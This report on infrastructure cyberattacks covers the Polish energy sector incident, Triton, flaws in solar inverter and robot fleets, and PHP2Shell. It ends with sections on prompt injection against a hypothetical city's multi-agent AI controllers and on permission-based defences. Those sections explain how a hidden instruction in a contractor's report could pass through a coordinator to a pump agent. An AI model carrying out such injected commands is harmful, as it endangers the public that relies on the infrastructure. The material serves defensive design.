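On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-security teams, every farm had a device that served as both firewall and remote access point. The device accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many farms. The attackers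 had wiped the devices, and investigators could not recover complete logs to check whether this happened.

Much of the equipment inside the farms still had its factory passwords. The attackers used these to disable the controllers that connect each farm to the local grid operator, and seem to have automated at least part of the work. At some sites, a control computer survived because it had a different administrator password, which the attackers tried and failed to guess.

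The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. Analyses indicated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, because they supplied too little of its power. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. These relays normally limit the damage from a bad central command, but they are not an independent check if an intruder who reaches the controller can also log in to them.

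The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had captured accounts with authority over the organisation's whole computer network, which let them use its central administration system to send destructive software to many machines. The organisation's security software detected and blocked the attack, but the small farms had no comparable monitoring.

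### How a wind farm led to a heating plant

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, lost a steam turbine and its water treatment system that morning. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant's staff first assumed one of them had made a mistake. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the intrusion to a wind farm.

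The farm communicated with the local grid operator over a private mobile network, which the operator also used for other sites. The network let any connected device contact any other. From the wind farm, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's own network. They had a week to explore before the attack. They also tried and failed to log in to the plant's main firewall on two occasions.

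Staff reset the damaged controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity. The city's old controllers might need to be restored the same way, which requires recent backups and people who know how to install them.

The attackers in Poland got in through weakly defended small sites, which supports central defence but not unified control. One competent team could have required a second login step and unique passwords at all 30 farms without commanding any of the machines. The heating plant also shows the risk of shared platforms, because its own firewall held and the attackers came in through a network it shared with a wind farm.

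CERT Polska recommends blocking connections between devices on such networks unless they need to communicate. A plant that can't verify how its provider has set up the network should trust that network no more than the internet. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) warns that the faulty configuration was common in Poland and is probably widespread elsewhere. The grid operators had protected their own control systems more carefully, requiring the farms to communicate through a restricted type of link that made it harder to get from a farm into the operator's network. A central controller can therefore be well protected from its sites even when the sites are exposed to one another.

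Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The system was separate from the plant's other controls, as engineering standards intend. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network to the network that ran the plant, and then reached the safety controllers. They installed malicious software, now called Triton, that gave them complete remote control of those controllers. They could have kept the plant from shutting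 down in an emergency.

The attackers' software had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators discovered the attack while looking into the unexplained shutdown. The outcome is modest evidence for stopping as a fallback when something looks wrong, because a chemical plant can usually stop safely. It is weak evidence that the defences were adequate, since better-written software might have stayed hidden until an emergency.

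Triton worked only on one model of safety controller, running particular versions of its internal software. Diversity therefore offered some protection, since a plant with a different model would have been safe from that program. But the FBI warned that attackers could design a similar program for other makers' equipment. The manufacturer fixed the weakness in 2018, though older versions of the software were still in use in 2022. After the attack, the same group broke in again to find out how the plant had responded. Because attackers may study a fix, engineers can't expect it to last the way a fix for a random failure would.

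The separate safety system forced the attackers to take an extra step and write special software. If the city's AI could change the limits on its own safety devices, an attacker who controlled the AI would not have to do either. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and using one-way links where other systems need their data.

### Services that can reach a whole fleet

A manufacturer's cloud service is often only a platform that its devices share. If the service can also send commands, an intruder can use it to control the devices as a single fleet, even if the company never meant to do so.

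*SUN:DOWN* (2025), a report by the security company Forescout, described 46 new weaknesses in products from three large makers of solar inverters, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Several were in the online services through which owners monitor their panels, and some could have let an outsider take over inverters. The report cited an estimate that an attacker who controlled 4.5 gigawatts, less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, could push the European grid's frequency down to 49 hertz, at which point the grid starts to cut off customers. The estimate depends on how much sun there is and how much reserve the grid has at that moment. The manufacturers fixed the weaknesses, and nobody is known to have used them to attack a grid.

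Germany's older solar inverters were dangerous because they were all set to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. An attacker with access to a manufacturer's service could disconnect many inverters at once without a shared setting or an unusual frequency, and could choose the hour when this would do the most damage.

Robots have had similar problems. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog had an undocumented remote-access service that could let outsiders reach robots in many places. Later that year they published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of newer Unitree robots, including humanoids. Through this flaw, a compromised robot could take over others within radio range without any central server. While the first weakness was in a shared platform, the Bluetooth flaw came from identical software, and disconnecting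 the robots from the cloud would not have removed it.

In February 2026, Sean Hollister reported in The Verge that a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller had found that he could reach about 7,000 of them in 24 countries. Because of a single mistake on DJI's servers, his login also worked for other people's machines, which gave him access to their cameras and maps of their homes. He reported the problem, and DJI corrected it centrally for all the machines, so owners did not have to install anything.

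### Whether household devices could black out a grid

The danger from such fleets depends on how the grid responds. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated attackers who switch on many air conditioners or water heaters at once, without needing access to any power station or control room. In their model of the Polish grid on a summer peak day, raising demand by 1% started a cascade that disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. They estimated that that increase would take about 210,000 air conditioners.

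Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They modelled protective equipment in more detail and simulated attacks on a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Some attacks split the grid into parts, and some triggered automatic defences that disconnected customers in a controlled way. But the grid survived a wide variety of attacks without a complete blackout.

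The reply is a good reason not to treat the 1% figure as a general threshold. It doesn't settle how dangerous such an attack would be in any particular country, because the two studies used different grids and different models of protection. Controlled disconnection also still leaves people without power. Protections can also fail to prevent a collapse or be disabled by attackers. Spain's defences did not stop the collapse of 2025, which came from high voltage, and Poland's attackers disabled the relays at two farms.

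Central control would make the attack easier to organise. Taking over 210,000 air conditioners one home at a time is a large task, whereas Sunrun's platform alone coordinates more than 110,000 Californian batteries. Each battery can also disturb the grid more than an appliance can, because it can supply power as well as draw it. If an intruder switches one from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5, other sources have to make up 10 kilowatts. But a company with a security team is probably harder to break into than a household that has never changed a password. The breach calculation also applies here, with many thousands of devices instead of 20 systems.

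### October 2026: one flaw in much of the web

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). On 20 October 2026, PHP's developers announced that they would fix two critical flaws the next day. The flaws could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) warned that the flaws might affect every version since PHP 5, and advised organisations that couldn't fix their servers immediately to consider taking them off public networks.

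The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by then (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution, much as airlines had grounded A320s the year before.

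Some attacks succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help exploit the flaws and took full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, after attacks on targets in four countries. These breaches are serious, but they affected a tiny share of the servers that run PHP. The number of systems with a flaw shows only how far an attack could reach.

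Servers running PHP shared the flaw but had no unified control, so after the developers published one set of fixes, each operator had to act separately. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Many servers ran versions that the developers no longer support. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026) told owners of those servers to isolate them and then move to a supported version, which can take far longer than installing an update.

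A single owner could have installed the fixes on every server faster, though a failed repair would then have left all of them exposed. Faster installation would not have shortened the delay before the fixes were released. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that the small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. In late November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a related flaw that reopened the same route, so an operator who had installed the October fix everywhere would have had to patch every server again.

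AI may make it cheaper to defend old systems without merging them. Ghanem cites a 2025 US government competition in which AI systems, working without human help, found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. They produced accepted repairs for about 37 of those 54 (68%), at an average cost of $152 a task. If the city could repair its 20 old programs that cheaply, it would have less reason to replace them for security. But the AI systems left about 26 of the planted flaws unrepaired, and attackers can use similar tools to look for flaws like these.

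### Deceiving an AI that commands others

An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI controller without breaking into it, by hiding an instruction in a web page, an email or a maintenance log that it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may carry out the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

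The problem can be worse when one agent directs others. In the city, a subordinate agent might read a contractor's report that contains a hidden instruction and pass a summary to the coordinator. The coordinator trusts the summary because it came from one of its own agents, and sends commands to the pump agent based on it. The pump agent never saw the report and has no grounds to reject a command from its coordinator.

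In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether hostile web content could make teams of AI agents run harmful programs. With the older model GPT-4o, it did so in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on which software coordinated the agents. Attacks could work even when the individual agents would have refused the same request. Newer models may resist better, so these percentages are a poor guide to a system built today. But how the deception spreads depends less on the model, because a coordinator has to rely on its agents' reports.

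Separate copies of one model have the same problem. Ghanem points out that if several AI roles share something, an attacker can target it in all of them, and that roles with the same tools and instructions can have the same weaknesses to prompt injection. False readings can have a similar effect to prompt injection, even though they contain no instructions. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that several studies by Saman Zonouz's laboratory have shown that manipulated data can trick AI systems. Zonouz wants a grid that keeps operating safely even after someone has compromised its AI.

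### What limited permissions can do

One way to approach that goal is to assume that the coordinator will sometimes be deceived, and to limit what it can do. An agent that reads email should have no access to the pumps. An agent that runs the pumps should accept only commands within a set range that the coordinator cannot widen. These limits make a successful deception less useful to an attacker, although they don't make the AI harder to fool.

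Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model plans the task from the user's request before reading any outside text. An ordinary program then tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that the rules don't allow for information from that source. In a standard test, the system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an AI without the protection. That drop is fairly small, but somebody has to write the rules, and a city's 20 systems would need many of them.

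Permissions do little to prevent harmful actions that the rules allow. If the AI is allowed to close the flood gates when it expects a flood, a convincing false forecast can make it close them. A narrower permission would prevent that, but would also keep the AI from acting on a correct forecast. Ghanem proposes setting an AI's freedom separately for each action, based on how serious, reversible and urgent the action is, how easily people can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. By those criteria, the city's AI could adjust street lights freely but would need approval from outside the AI to open a gate above a public path.

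Such approval can greatly reduce the chance of the worst outcome. In the earlier calculation, attackers had a 1% chance per year of breaching the controller. If dangerous commands also have to pass a separate guard program, and attackers have an independent 5% chance of defeating it, they can send such a command in 1 year in 2,000 on average. If the guard accepts the controller's administrator password, the chance returns to about 1 in 100 per year.

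Many of the Polish wind farms had divided their networks into separate segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the divisions. They probably used an account that could enter every segment, and if no such account had existed, they could have created one. PHP servers had a similar weakness, because an attacker's program could do whatever the server allowed PHP to do.

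A permission is safer if nobody can change it over the network. The safety controllers that Triton attacked have a physical key switch, and one of its positions allows reprogramming. The FBI recommends controlling who may turn the key, checking its position regularly and showing operators an alarm whenever it is set to allow changes. The city could put a similar switch on its flood gates, so that someone would have to go there and turn a key to change their safety limits.
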